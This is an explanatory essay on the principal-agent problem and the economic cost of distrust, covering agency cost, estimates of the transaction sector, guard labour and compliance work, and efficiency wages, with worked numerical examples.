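# The principal-agent problem and the economic cost of not being able to trust agents

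## What the principal-agent problem is and what it costs

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone else to do a task the way you want it done. The principal is the person or body the task is done for. The agent is the person, firm or, more recently, AI system that does the task and has some freedom in how to do it. Shareholders rely on managers in this way, patients on doctors, and citizens on officials. Agents have their own aims and principals cannot watch everything, so principals spend money on supervision, audits, incentive pay and rules. They still lose some value because these measures don't fully align what agents do with what principals want.

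A woman owns a shop but no longer has time to run it, so she hires a manager. He decides what to stock, when to mark goods down and how hard to work on a slow afternoon. She would like him to recount the stock every Sunday, but he would rather stay at home. She visits once a week and reads the accounts.

The owner never sees much of what her manager does, a problem economists call hidden action, or moral hazard. The accounts are an imperfect guide to his conduct because results depend partly on luck. Arrow (1984) points out in *The Economics of Agency* that without luck, the principal could infer the agent's conduct from the outcome. Suppose a diligent manager has a good year eight times in ten, and an idle manager has one five times in ten. If the owner initially thinks the two kinds equally likely, one bad year makes the odds five to two that her manager is idle. If she dismissed every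 manager after one bad year, two in seven of those dismissed would be diligent.

Hidden information is a different obstacle, in which the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not. The manager hears what customers ask for. When he orders forty winter coats, the owner can count them but cannot tell whether forty was the right number. He also knew more than she did about his own ability when she hired him. Insurers call this kind of problem adverse selection. For example, people who expect to die young buy more life insurance. Arrow preferred plainer terms such as "hidden information" because the insurance terms strictly fit only special cases.

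In his model of hidden action, the agent chooses an action *a*. The outcome *x*, a sum of money, depends on *a* and on chance. The principal sees only *x*, so she pays a fee *s(x)* based on *x* and keeps *x − s(x)*. The agent picks the action that gives him the highest expected value of *V[s(x)] − W(a)*, where *V* is what the money is worth to him and *W* is the burden of the action. The principal sets the fee knowing this, and the fee must leave him at least as well off as his next best job would. Their interests conflict because the agent bears the whole burden *W(a)*, while part of the benefit of his effort goes to the principal.

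### The two conditions

The principal-agent problem arises only when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see or verify everything that matters.

Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, showed that if the fee gives both parties the same attitude to risky payoffs, the agent will always choose the act that the principal most wants. The principal then has no need to watch him. (For AI systems, the degree to which the system pursues what its principal wants is called alignment.) The shop owner could get close to this by letting the shop to the manager for a fixed rent. The manager would keep everything above the rent, so each pound he wasted would be his own. In Arrow's notation the fee is *s(x) = x − c*, where *c* is the rent. This solves the problem completely if the agent does not mind risk, but most people do. A tenant with small savings could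 lose them in one wet summer, and no company president could personally bear the swings in a large corporation's income.

If interests still differ but the owner sees everything the manager does and can prove it, she can tie his pay to his conduct. She can pay him the full wage if he recounts the stock on Sunday and nothing if he does not. Ross notes that a fee tied directly to the act can always force a particular act, and that the theory then loses most of its interest. He also thought that principals might be able to monitor but still find it uneconomic. If the owner catches the manager idling but no court could confirm it, she cannot make his pay depend on it. She also cannot write down beforehand what he should do in every situation that may arise, so they have what economists call an incomplete contract.

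Both conditions are easy to see in blood donation. AcaWiki's *Gifts and exchanges* recounts Arrow's 1972 review of a book by Richard Titmuss that argued against paying donors. Paid blood more often carried hepatitis, and at the time nobody could test donated blood for the virus. Hospitals needed donors to tell the truth about infection, and only paid donors had a reason to lie. Ending payment would have brought donors' interests back into line with the hospitals', while a reliable test would have meant that hospitals didn't have to rely on donors' honesty.

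### Agency cost

Where both conditions hold, delegation creates what Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, call agency cost. They divide it into monitoring cost, bonding cost and residual loss. Monitoring cost is what the principal spends on observing and restraining the agent, including through budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as inspection. Bonding cost is what the agent spends on making his good conduct credible, for instance by paying for an outside audit. Residual loss is the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those the principal would want.

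Put numbers on the shop. It would yield 100 a year if the owner ran it herself. With a manager in charge she spends 6 on checks, he spends 2 on guarantees, and his decisions still cost the shop 5. The agency cost is 6 + 2 + 5 = 13, and the shop yields 87. (The manager's wage is a separate matter; she would owe that to a perfect manager too.)

Only 8 of the 13 would show up in anyone's books. The rest comes from things like missed sales, which is one reason the total for a whole economy is so hard to measure. Jensen and Meckling build their model around perquisites such as thick carpets and purchases from friends, but they suspect that more is lost because a manager with a small stake has less reason to look for profitable new ventures. An inspection will not reveal that loss, because the ventures were never started.

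The owner does not spend more on checks to recover the last 5 because further checks achieve less for the money. Comparing the till with the bank deposits costs little and catches a good deal. Finding out whether the manager could have got a better price from another supplier takes days and may be inconclusive. The figures below are invented, but they follow Jensen and Meckling's assumption that each extra unit of monitoring restrains the agent less than the one before.

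| Owner's checks | Manager's guarantees | Remaining loss | Agency cost | Shop yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 78 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 17 | 83 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 86 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 87 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 86.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 85.5 |

Going from 4 to 6 costs her 2 and saves 3. Going from 6 to 8 costs another 2 and saves only 1.5, so she stops at 6. In general, if *L(m)* is the loss that remains after she spends *m* on checks, she wants to minimize *m + L(m)*, which happens when one more unit spent on checks saves exactly one unit of loss. Spending more to eliminate the remaining loss would leave her poorer.

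A sensible owner may therefore tolerate some misconduct. Jensen and Meckling argue that calling the 13 waste because 100 was possible is like calling an economy inefficient because iron ore is not free. They call this mistake the "Nirvana" form of analysis, a label they take from the economist Harold Demsetz. The 100 was available only if the owner stood behind the counter herself, and she hired a manager because her time was worth more elsewhere. A critic who calls the arrangement inefficient has to describe a feasible one that does better and explain why people have not already adopted it.

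Jensen and Meckling argue that a founder who sells part of his firm bears the loss from his own later overspending, because buyers foresee it and pay less for their shares. Suppose he sells 30 per cent of a firm worth 100. A dollar of the firm's money spent on his own comfort now costs him only 70 cents, so he spends more freely. If everyone expects this to reduce the firm's value to 90, buyers will pay 27 for their share instead of 30. The founder ends up with 27 in cash and shares worth 63, so he bears the entire loss of 10. He therefore has good reason to keep the loss small, and will voluntarily offer audits and limits on his own powers.

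This reasoning is sound when buyers can estimate the loss and refuse to pay for it. It is much weaker for a patient who cannot judge the treatment or a taxpayer who cannot take her taxes elsewhere. In those cases, the person who could reduce the agency cost may not be the one who bears it.

The sum of 13 leaves out the cost of delegation that never happens. If the best available manager would have cost the owner 40 in checks and losses, she might have stayed behind the counter or closed the shop. *Trust, Growth and Well-being* (Algan and Cahuc, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Two strangers can each put a sum *I* into a joint project. If both are honest, each gains *Y*. If one cheats, the honest partner loses his stake. When a share *s* of the population is honest, an honest person expects to gain *sY − (1 − s)I*, which is positive only if *s* is greater than *I/(Y + I)*. With a stake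 of 10 and a possible gain of 5, more than two people in three must be honest before anyone invests. Otherwise the project does not take place, and no record exists of what it would have earned. The paper opens by citing John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1848 that the main obstacle to large-scale business in some European countries was the shortage of people fit to handle large sums of money.

### Problems that look similar

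The owner's shop can do badly even if her manager wants exactly what she wants, because he may be bad at the job. He might order forty coats because he misreads the season. A profit share will not improve his judgement, though training might. In practice the owner will find it hard to tell poor judgement from divided interests, since either can leave her with forty unsold coats. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, assumed agents who are honest and dutiful throughout and reached, with one exception, essentially the same predictions as standard agency theory. He concluded that delegation itself may cause effects that economists usually attribute to self-seeking. If so, firms would still need some of their spending on checking even if every agent were honest, and that part should not be counted as a cost of distrust.

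Theft by outsiders is easier to separate in principle, because a shoplifter has no authority from the owner, while a manager who takes money from the till uses access she gave him. But the same camera can record both kinds of theft, and some statistics also combine the two. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev use the term guard labour for work that enforces claims and discipline and does not itself produce goods or services, which includes the work of night watchmen as well as supervisors.

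Coordination can fail even among competent people who want the same thing. Two branch managers, both devoted to the owner, may each order coats for both branches when only one of them should. A shared order book fixes this, and neither manager needs an incentive. Economists count such costs as transaction costs, along with the costs of finding a trading partner and enforcing a deal. Transaction costs are a broader category than agency costs. Jensen and Meckling also use "agency costs" broadly, saying that they arise in any joint effort, including the writing of their paper. But they mean that a co-author can shirk, which again requires interests that differ.

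### Origins and remedies

Adam Smith gave the classic early statement of the problem in *The Wealth of Nations*. He wrote that directors of joint-stock companies manage "other people's money" and can't be expected to watch over it as carefully as partners watch over their own. He added, in the fuller passage reprinted by the online library Bibliomania, that most shareholders seldom pretend to understand the business and accept whatever dividend the directors think proper. The passage thus describes both the conflict of interest and the shareholders' limited knowledge of the business. Writers usually date it to 1776, but according to Standard Ebooks' *Editor’s Introduction*, the section on trading companies first appeared in the third edition, at the end of 1784.

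Smith thought that negligence must always prevail, more or less, in joint-stock companies, and that they could seldom compete with private traders without a monopoly. The modern theory had to explain why people still invest in them. In 1973 Ross defined the agency relationship generally, as one party acting for another in some domain of decisions, and applied it to the state and the governed as well as to employer and employee. Three years later Jensen and Meckling opened their paper with a quotation from Smith and replied that investors expect some negligence and pay less for their shares, and that the company can still be worth founding.

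Arrow wrote in 1972 that "virtually every commercial transaction has within itself an element of trust". Algan and Cahuc, who quote him, say this is because no one can write and enforce contracts for every contingency. Principals have five main remedies for the gaps this leaves.

The shop owner can supervise the manager and threaten to dismiss him. The threat works only if he would be worse off without the job, which usually means that he earns an agency rent, a reward above his next best alternative that exists because she cannot perfectly observe or replace him. She can tie his pay to results, which brings his interests closer to hers but does not make his conduct easier to observe. She can have an independent auditor examine the accounts he prepares. She can also use contracts and rules to limit what he may decide alone. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that large organisations of many kinds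 do this by separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them.

The remaining remedy is to rely on reputation and shared norms, by choosing a manager who has a good name to lose or who would be ashamed to cheat. *Principled Agents* (The American Interest, 2013) argues that under strong norms, agents "in effect monitor themselves". Its examples are doctors, architects, professors and software engineers, whose work is too complex to measure and pay for by the piece.

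## How much of the economy goes into managing distrust

Only part of an economy's agency cost appears in accounts. Economists have estimated that part by counting the industries, occupations or tasks they associate with it. Their estimates range from about 1 per cent of wages to about half of national output. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes, and above all from how it treats managers.

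### The transaction sector

The largest estimate comes from *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970* (Wallis and North, 1986). It measures transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing exchanges. For a seller, these are the costs he would not bear if he were selling to himself. A man who sold his house to himself would need no estate agent, advertisement or title insurance, so those are transaction costs. For a buyer, they are whatever she spends on the purchase that the seller does not receive, such as legal fees and the time she spends looking at houses. The costs of turning inputs into outputs are transformation costs.

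Nobody records the unpaid time people spend on their own purchases, so Wallis and North counted only what people pay for. They included all the resources used by industries whose main business is exchange, namely wholesale and retail trade, finance, insurance and real estate. In every other industry they counted only the wages of certain occupations, mainly managers, foremen, inspectors, clerks, sales workers, accountants, lawyers and guards. The transaction sector therefore includes a bank's janitor and a car factory's typists, but not the factory's janitor. They left out transport because a couch delivered to the living room is a different product from a couch in the shop.

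| Share of US GNP (%) | 1870 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Transaction workers in other industries | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Government | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Total | 24.2 | 46.7 |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. If one also includes all spending on defence, police and general administration, the total rises from 26.1 to 54.7 per cent.

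Little of this spending has to do with distrust. Trade, finance, insurance and real estate make up about two-thirds of the 1970 total, and most of what they do is exchange. Perfectly honest people would still need a supermarket to find food. The 10.4 per cent spent inside other firms is closer to agency cost because it includes supervisors' wages, but it also includes the wages of many clerks. Of the 30.2 million Americans in transaction occupations in 1970, 14.2 million were clerical workers. A clerk who types an invoice passes on information that the firm would need even if its staff were perfectly loyal.

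The hardest cases to classify were those without any exchange. Wallis and North imagine a castaway who fits a lock to his door after a monkey learns to open it. He is protecting his property but has made no transaction. They admit that they do not know whether the same is true of someone who locks out a burglar in Manhattan. They decided to include guards and police. The case is easier to classify in principal-agent terms, because neither the monkey nor the burglar is anyone's agent.

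The growth of the sector is also weak evidence that people came to trust each other less. Wallis and North suggest three causes but say they have not proved any of them. The first does concern trust. As markets widened and cities grew, people dealt more often with strangers, so they needed detailed contracts and ways to enforce them where they had once relied on long acquaintance. The other two are the spread of large factories, which needed a steady flow of materials and a sales department to sell the output, and the growth of government rules. Some of the rise appears only because work that people once did unpaid moved into the market, where statisticians could count it.

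The economic historian William Parker reviewed the estimates and called the transaction costs "sheer, reckless, glorious spendthrift waste". If he was right, national accounts overstate what an economy produces, and the whole transaction sector should be subtracted. Wallis and North (1988), in *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?*, found that this would cut annual growth between 1870 and 1970 from 3.50 to 3.18 per cent. But the accounts already treat most transaction services as intermediate goods, which firms buy to make something else. About 40 per cent of the output of trade and finance in 1970 went to other businesses. Deducting only the services treated as final output reduced growth to 3.43 per cent.

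Their main answer to Parker was that profit-seeking firms pay most of these costs and would not do so unless they got something in return. This resembles Jensen and Meckling's reply to critics who compare real firms with impossible ones. The argument shows that the spending benefits the firm that pays for it, but it is less certain that society gains as much. In a counterexample from the 1986 paper, an owner paints his house to make its defects harder to see, and the buyer has to spend more to discover its true condition. Both act sensibly, but together they are poorer than if the owner had not painted.

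### Guard labour

Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, counted people who enforce claims and discipline. They began with a model economy in which workers choose how hard to work, employers choose how closely to monitor them, and some people only monitor others. As the US counterparts of these monitors, they counted supervisors, private guards, police, court and prison staff, soldiers, civilian employees of the Department of Defense, and workers who make military equipment. They added the unemployed and prisoners, because an employer's threat of dismissal works only if other jobs are hard to find, and the threat of the law depends on prisons. To keep recessions from inflating the count, they measured unemployment at the peaks of the business cycle.

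On this definition, guard labour grew from 6.0 per cent of the labour force in 1890 to 26.1 per cent in 2002. Excluding prisoners and the unemployed, it came to roughly one employee in five. *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) puts the share at 19.5 per cent in 1950 and 29.4 per cent in 2017. It defines guard labour as occupations devoted to getting work out of others, so its figures do not simply extend the earlier series.

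Supervisors account for about 15.7 of the 26.1 points in 2002, so the total depends heavily on who counts as a supervisor. Bowles and Jayadev used the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which describes over a thousand jobs and records whether each deals mainly with people, data or things. They counted a job as supervisory if it deals mainly with people and involves supervising them. By this definition, supervisors made up 11.7 per cent of the labour force in 1979. They compared this figure with surveys from about the same time by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, which asked people what authority they had.

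| Who counts as a supervisor, about 1980 | Share of US labour force (%) |
|---|---|
| Sets tasks, tools or pace for more than one subordinate | 19.7 |
| Can affect the pay, promotion or dismissal of more than one subordinate | 15.4 |
| Does both | 10.6 |
| Can impose sanctions without anyone else's approval | 12.4 |
| Census category "managers and administrators" | 11.2 |

Bowles and Jayadev are reassured that several of these figures are close to their own, though they recognise that the agreement is partly luck. In Wright's surveys, 15 per cent of managers had no supervisory authority, while more than half of professionals and technicians and two-fifths of craft workers had some. The errors happen to cancel in the total. None of the definitions measures how much of the week a supervisor spends supervising, and Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that foremen also solve technical and coordination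 problems.

Critics have objected to counting supervisors at all. A commentary by Econlib (2007), an economics website, pointed out that supervisors are the largest group in a category whose name suggests policemen. It argued that if supervision added nothing to output, firms could make money by doing less of it, and workers could do better by leaving to work for themselves. The point about the name is fair. The argument about profit is aimed at a claim that the 2004 paper does not make. Bowles and Jayadev write that calling such workers unproductive does not mean they are unnecessary, and in their model closer watching does make people work harder. (They also argue that firms watch too much and pay too little, but this does not affect the count.)

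A larger problem with using guard labour to measure distrust of agents is that much of it protects against outsiders. Soldiers face foreign armies, and night watchmen are mostly there to stop burglars. Even if every employee were perfectly loyal, most of the soldiers would still be needed.

#### Comparing countries

Bowles and Jayadev also compared seventeen advanced economies, leaving out guards and police for lack of data. The share ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in the United Kingdom and the United States. Supervisors made up 4.4 per cent in Sweden and about three times as much in the United States.

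Countries where people trust less tend to have more government regulation. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2008) found a strong negative correlation between regulation and trust across countries, whether the trust was in other people, companies or political institutions.

Guard labour is harder to read as a sign of distrust, partly because the count combines very different things. Spain and Greece rank near the top because of high unemployment, which has many causes besides the need to discipline workers. The United States also ranks near the top, with less than half their unemployment rate but 1.5 times as many supervisors. The figures also count only specialists. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that the Swiss may do more of the enforcing themselves, whereas an American kept awake by a party is more likely to call the police than to call the neighbour. A country could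 therefore have few guards either because people behave well without being watched or because they watch one another.

In the small group of rich countries for which Bowles and Jayadev had data, those with more income inequality tended to have more guard labour, with a correlation of 0.91. They do not claim that inequality causes guard labour to rise, and a correlation across so few countries could have many explanations.

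Differences in what countries produce do not explain all the variation in supervision. In surveys of African manufacturers during the 1990s, supervisors made up 1.8 per cent of employees in Ghana's food-processing firms and 9.5 per cent in Zambia's. The surveys do not show whether the Zambian firms had less reliable workers, had harder problems to solve, or just used the title of supervisor differently.

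### Compliance work

A newer method counts tasks instead of whole jobs. A nurse, for example, may spend a small part of her day on paperwork that a regulator requires, and this method can count that part without classing her as a compliance worker. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, took 19,636 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, and rated how closely each task related to regulation. They used keywords, their own reading and language-processing software. They then weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation, and the occupations by what employers spent on them, using a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces.

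From 2002 to 2014 the average firm spent between 1.34 and 3.33 per cent of its wage bill on regulation-related tasks. The higher figure includes tax compliance and defines these tasks more loosely. The total for 2014 was $239 billion, or $289 billion with equipment. These figures leave out outside lawyers and accountants, structures such as reinforced walls, and investments that firms abandoned because of regulatory risk. *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a yearly series in which the share rose slowly between 2002 and 2014, from about 1.48 to 1.58 per cent on the narrow measure and from about 3.54 to just under 3.84 per cent on the broad one.

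OECD economists Andrews, Turban and Tyros (2026) apply the same approach more widely in *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*. They find that compliance tasks took 4.0 per cent of US wages in 2012 and 4.2 per cent in 2024. In Australia the share stayed at about 4.5 per cent. In Europe, where they measured employment instead of wages, the share rose from 3.7 per cent in 2011 to 3.9 per cent in 2023.

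The OECD's *Time for a regulatory reset* (2025) lists compliance tasks as completing forms, reporting, audits, inspections and ensuring that work meets laws and standards. Only some of these tasks exist because a firm acts as an agent for people who cannot watch it. A broker holds clients' money, and a company's directors spend shareholders' money. If brokers and directors wanted exactly what their clients and shareholders want, most of the rules on custody and disclosure would be unnecessary, as would much of the paperwork.

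Pollution rules do not address a principal-agent problem, because the people who live downwind of a factory did not hire it. A factory manager who was perfectly loyal to the owners might pollute more, so a technician who measures the smoke would still be needed even if every agent could be trusted. Technical standards would also still be needed, because firms that want the same thing still have to agree on the size of a plug. Only some tax collection involves an agent. An employer who withholds income tax from wages collects it as the state's agent, but a firm that pays tax on its own profits is not acting for anyone else.

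The cost of compliance also depends on how governments write their rules. Trebbi and colleagues found that the share of wages spent on compliance is about 47 per cent higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. They attribute this partly to exemptions for small firms and partly to fixed costs that large firms can spread over more staff, neither of which has much to do with how much anyone trusts medium-sized firms.

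So agents could account for at most 4.2 per cent of wages in the United States on this measure, and the true share must be smaller. This share cannot be added to the guard labour figures, because a benefits manager who fills in government forms may already appear there as a supervisor.

### A count by occupation

A more direct way to isolate agency cost is to ask whether each job would exist if every agent wanted exactly what the principal wants. Wallis and North's table of occupations for 1970 is short enough to sort by hand. It covers 30.2 million people, or 38 per cent of US workers. The other roughly 50 million, such as machinists, nurses and farmers, are assumed to do work that would exist anyway.

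| Occupation, 1970 | Workers (thousands) | Would the job exist with perfectly loyal agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 14,208 | Mainly yes |
| Sales workers | 5,625 | Mainly yes |
| Managers, including farm managers | 6,557 | Mixed |
| Foremen | 1,617 | Mixed |
| Guards and police | 747 | Mixed |
| Accountants | 712 | Mixed |
| Personnel and labour relations staff | 296 | Mixed |
| Lawyers and judges | 273 | Mixed |
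| Inspectors | 201 | Mainly no |

The sorting is a judgement, and readers can reclassify any row they disagree with. If all agents were loyal, most sales workers would remain, because customers would still need someone to tell them what is in stock. Managers would still want accounts to know which products lose money, though they would have less use for an auditor. Lawyers would still have to settle what should happen when neither side has done anything wrong. Guards would still be needed to stop burglars, but not to watch the staff. Inspectors would come closest to disappearing, though they would still catch some honest mistakes.

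Counting only the jobs marked "mainly no" gives a low figure of 201,000 people, or about 0.3 per cent of workers. Adding every job marked "mixed" gives a high figure of 10.4 million, or about 13 per cent. Managers and foremen account for four-fifths of the gap, and without them the high figure falls to 2.8 per cent. Each tenth of their working time that managers and foremen spend checking on people adds about one percentage point, so the estimate is about 4 points higher if they spend half the week on it than if they spend a tenth.

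These figures are old, and managers have become more numerous since. Replacing the 10 per cent of workers who were managers and foremen in 1970 with Bowles and Jayadev's 15.7 per cent for supervisors in 2002, with everything else unchanged, raises the high figure to between 18 and 19 per cent. The specialists are still a small group by comparison. The Center for American Progress's *Low Standards Hurt Security Officers' Ability To Make Ends Meet* counts 1.2 million security officers in the United States in 2023, less than 1 per cent of workers. Repeating the count on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' current occupational tables, which are much finer, would change the totals and separate more of the specialists. Managers would still be in the mixed group, because an occupational title does not record how someone divides her time.

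The true total could also exceed the high figure. Some of the people marked "mainly yes" do a little checking, as when a clerk compares time sheets with the payroll. The table also omits the craft workers and technicians who supervised others in Wright's surveys, cameras and locks, money lost to fraud, and the residual loss from decisions that no one checks.

#### Managers in a firm where nobody shirks

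Counting every manager would overstate how much of the economy goes into managing distrust, because firms also need managers for other reasons. In the economist Luis Garicano's model in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), everyone works as hard as they can and wants the same thing, but the firm still has managers because some problems are too hard for the people who first meet them.

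Production in the model consists of solving problems, some common and some rare. Learning to solve more kinds of problem is costly. A worker who cannot solve a problem may ask someone else, but answering takes up that person's time. Teaching every worker about faults that turn up once a year would be wasteful, so the firm does better to teach them all the common problems and employ a few specialists for the rare ones. The result looks like an ordinary hierarchy, in which workers pass up only the problems they cannot solve, and the firm can add a smaller layer of managers above the first to handle any that remain.

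Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and can solve a share *F* of them. Each question takes *h* hours of a manager's time. Then *n* workers send up *n(1 − F)* questions an hour, and a manager is fully occupied when

*n = 1 / [h(1 − F)]*.

If workers solve 80 per cent of problems and each question takes a quarter of an hour, one manager can serve 20 workers. Say that he can answer four-fifths of what reaches him. The team then solves 96 per cent of its problems, or 19.2 an hour among 21 people, which is 0.91 each. Without a manager each worker would solve 0.80. He has raised output per person by about 14 per cent without watching anybody. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of his training.)

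An occupational survey would record this man as the supervisor of 20 people. If a firm's problems became harder, it would need more people like him, and its share of supervisors would rise even if everyone stayed just as honest. Something similar may explain a pattern that Bowles and Jayadev found puzzling. In countries with incomes above $10,000 per person, supervisors outnumbered the unemployed by about 20 per cent, while poorer countries had only half as many supervisors as unemployed people. One explanation they offer is that richer countries use more skilled methods of production and their supervisors spend more time training workers and solving problems.

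Garicano's model shows that managers could exist without any conflict of interest, but it doesn't rule out that real managers also monitor workers. Where researchers have separated monitoring from coordination, they have found that monitoring matters. Bowles and Jayadev describe a study of US trucking by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard. In the 1980s, trucking companies installed trip recorders, which logged how fast a driver went and how long he stopped. Companies could read the record only after the trip ended, so they could use it to check on the driver but not to direct trucks to their next load. Drivers with recorders slowed down, and company fleets won business from drivers who owned their trucks and had always paid for their own fuel.

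## Supervision and the threat of dismissal

A trip recorder changes how a driver behaves only if he has something to lose when the company reads it. The same is true of supervision in general. Suppose a worker can spare himself effort he values at *e* by shirking. His employer catches him with probability *p* and dismisses him, and he then loses *R*, the amount by which this job is better than whatever he would do next. On average shirking costs him *pR*, so he works if

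*pR ≥ e*.

*R* is the worker's agency rent, or how much more the job is worth to him than his next best alternative. If he could immediately find an equally good job, *R* would be zero and he would shirk however closely his employer watched. If shirking saves him effort worth 20 and she catches one shirker in ten, *R* has to be at least 200. If she catches one in two, 40 is enough. Economists call pay set above the going rate to deter shirking an efficiency wage.

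Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, derived the condition for a whole labour market. Gary Becker and George Stigler had already applied similar reasoning to officials in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). For an inspector, *e* is the bribe he turns down. If someone offers him 1,000 and his superiors discover one bribe in twenty, his post must be worth 20,000 more to him than his next best job for him to refuse.

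A worker who expects to leave soon has little to lose from dismissal, so he is harder to discipline. Cutting a shirker's pay instead of dismissing him does not help, because at the lower wage he has even less reason to work. Firms should also pay more where shirking is hard to see or does a lot of damage, for instance by breaking machinery. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that firms with more capital per worker pay more to apparently similar workers, and suggest that their theory may partly explain this.

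In their model the employer never dismisses a diligent worker by mistake, but real supervisors sometimes do. If she wrongly dismisses diligent workers with probability *f*, working hard lowers a worker's chance of dismissal by only *p − f*, and the condition becomes *(p − f)R ≥ e*. With *e* = 20, *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05, the rent has to be about 133 instead of 100. If she is as likely to dismiss diligent workers as idle ones, the threat of dismissal gives nobody a reason to work hard.

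### The choice between supervision and rent

An employer can satisfy the condition by watching workers more or by paying them more. Suppose shirking saves a worker effort worth 20 a month, and catching a shirker with probability *p* costs 500*p* per worker per month in supervisors' time. For simplicity, suppose also that a worker who is caught loses only that month's rent. The rent must then be 20/*p*, and the firm wants to minimise 500*p* + 20/*p*.

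| Chance of catching a shirker | Supervision | Rent | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 150 | 67 | 217 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 50 | 250 |

The firm chooses *p* = 0.2, where a little more supervision costs as much as it saves in rent (500 = 20/*p*²). It spends 100 on supervision and 100 on rent.

Bowles and Jayadev argue that firms that choose in this way supervise too much, a general pattern they call "too much stick, not enough carrot". The 100 spent on supervision uses up time the supervisor could have spent producing something, while the other 100 only moves from the firm to the worker. If the firm halved the chance of detection to 0.1, it would be 50 worse off and the worker 100 better off. The same work would get done, and supervisors' time worth 50 would be free for something else.

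The argument also matters for measuring agency cost. The firm pays the full 200 for supervision and rent, but only the supervision is a cost to the economy. The guard labour count described in the previous section includes the supervisor but not the rent. Bowles and Jayadev ask whether such rents should count as transaction costs at all.

Taken to its limit, though, the argument implies that firms should supervise hardly anyone and pay very large rents. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of detection, the rent in the example would be 2,000 a month. Firms paying that much would hire far fewer people, and the calculation for a single worker leaves out the losses to those without jobs.

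### The unemployment that rents cause

If one firm pays more than the others, its workers would lose the higher wage if they were dismissed. But when every firm pays more, a dismissed worker can find another job at the same high wage, so he loses nothing. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, unemployment restores discipline, because higher wages lead firms to hire fewer people and a dismissed worker then has to spend some time without a job.

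The job must still be worth *e/p* more to him than being out of work, which is 100 if *e* is 20 and the firm catches a shirker with a probability of 0.2 each month. He receives this 100 gradually, as a monthly premium over the pay that would just compensate him for his effort and lost unemployment benefit. Suppose 2 per cent of workers leave their jobs each month for reasons other than shirking, and 5 per cent of the labour force is unemployed. For unemployment to stay constant, the unemployed must find jobs at a rate of 38 per cent a month. The advantage of having a job therefore ends at a rate of 40 per cent a month, which is the 2 per cent rate at which workers leave plus the 38 per cent rate at which he would have found a job if unemployed. Adding 1 per cent for impatience gives a monthly premium of 0.41 × 100 = 41.

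In general, if *b* is the rate at which people leave jobs, *u* the unemployment rate and *r* the interest rate, the premium is

*(e/p)(b/u + r)*.

| Unemployment rate (%) | Average months out of work | Monthly premium needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 41 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 201 |

As unemployment approaches zero, the premium grows without limit, so full employment and diligent workers are incompatible in the model. The unemployed would work for less than the going wage, but no employer believes they would work hard at the lower wage. Higher unemployment benefits don't change the premium, but firms must pay it on top of the benefits, so wages have to rise when benefits do.

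Shapiro and Stiglitz partly support the claim that firms supervise too much. When firms can choose how closely to watch, and output rises in proportion to employment, they find both too much monitoring and too much employment. A tax on monitoring would then make people better off overall by reducing the number of jobs, because the saving in supervision is worth more than the lost output. In other cases they cannot say whether employment is too high or too low, because firms make two errors with opposite effects. A firm treats the whole wage as the cost of hiring someone, though the cost to society is only the worker's effort, and this leads it to hire too few people. It also ignores that each person it hires makes it easier for shirkers dismissed elsewhere to find work, which leads it to hire too many.

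A further difficulty for Bowles and Jayadev is that they count the unemployed as guard labour too. If firms replaced supervision with higher rents, some guard labour would only move from supervisors to the unemployed in their count. Their comparison of countries looks consistent with this. The United States had between 50 and 90 per cent more supervisors than Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but only about half as much unemployment. Sweden had two-fifths fewer supervisors than Norway and one and a half times its unemployment rate. But these are only a few countries, and unemployment has many causes.

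How much unemployment comes from this source is uncertain. Shapiro and Stiglitz think it is significant, especially in lower-paid manual work, but do not claim that it is the most important kind. A dismissed worker may also lose the use of skills specific to his old firm, have to move house, or end up in a worse job. The risk of such losses gives him a reason to work, so where they are large, less unemployment is needed to motivate him.

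### Pay that the worker can forfeit

In the earlier example, halving the chance of detection made the worker 100 better off and the firm 50 worse off. If he paid the firm 75 a month for the job, both would gain 25. Becker and Stigler proposed something like this for officials. A recruit pays an entrance fee, receives the interest on it as extra salary, and gets the fee back as a pension if he retires without being caught in misconduct. He has a lot to lose throughout his career, but over his lifetime the job pays no more than an honest job elsewhere. The rent therefore need not attract more applicants than there are posts.

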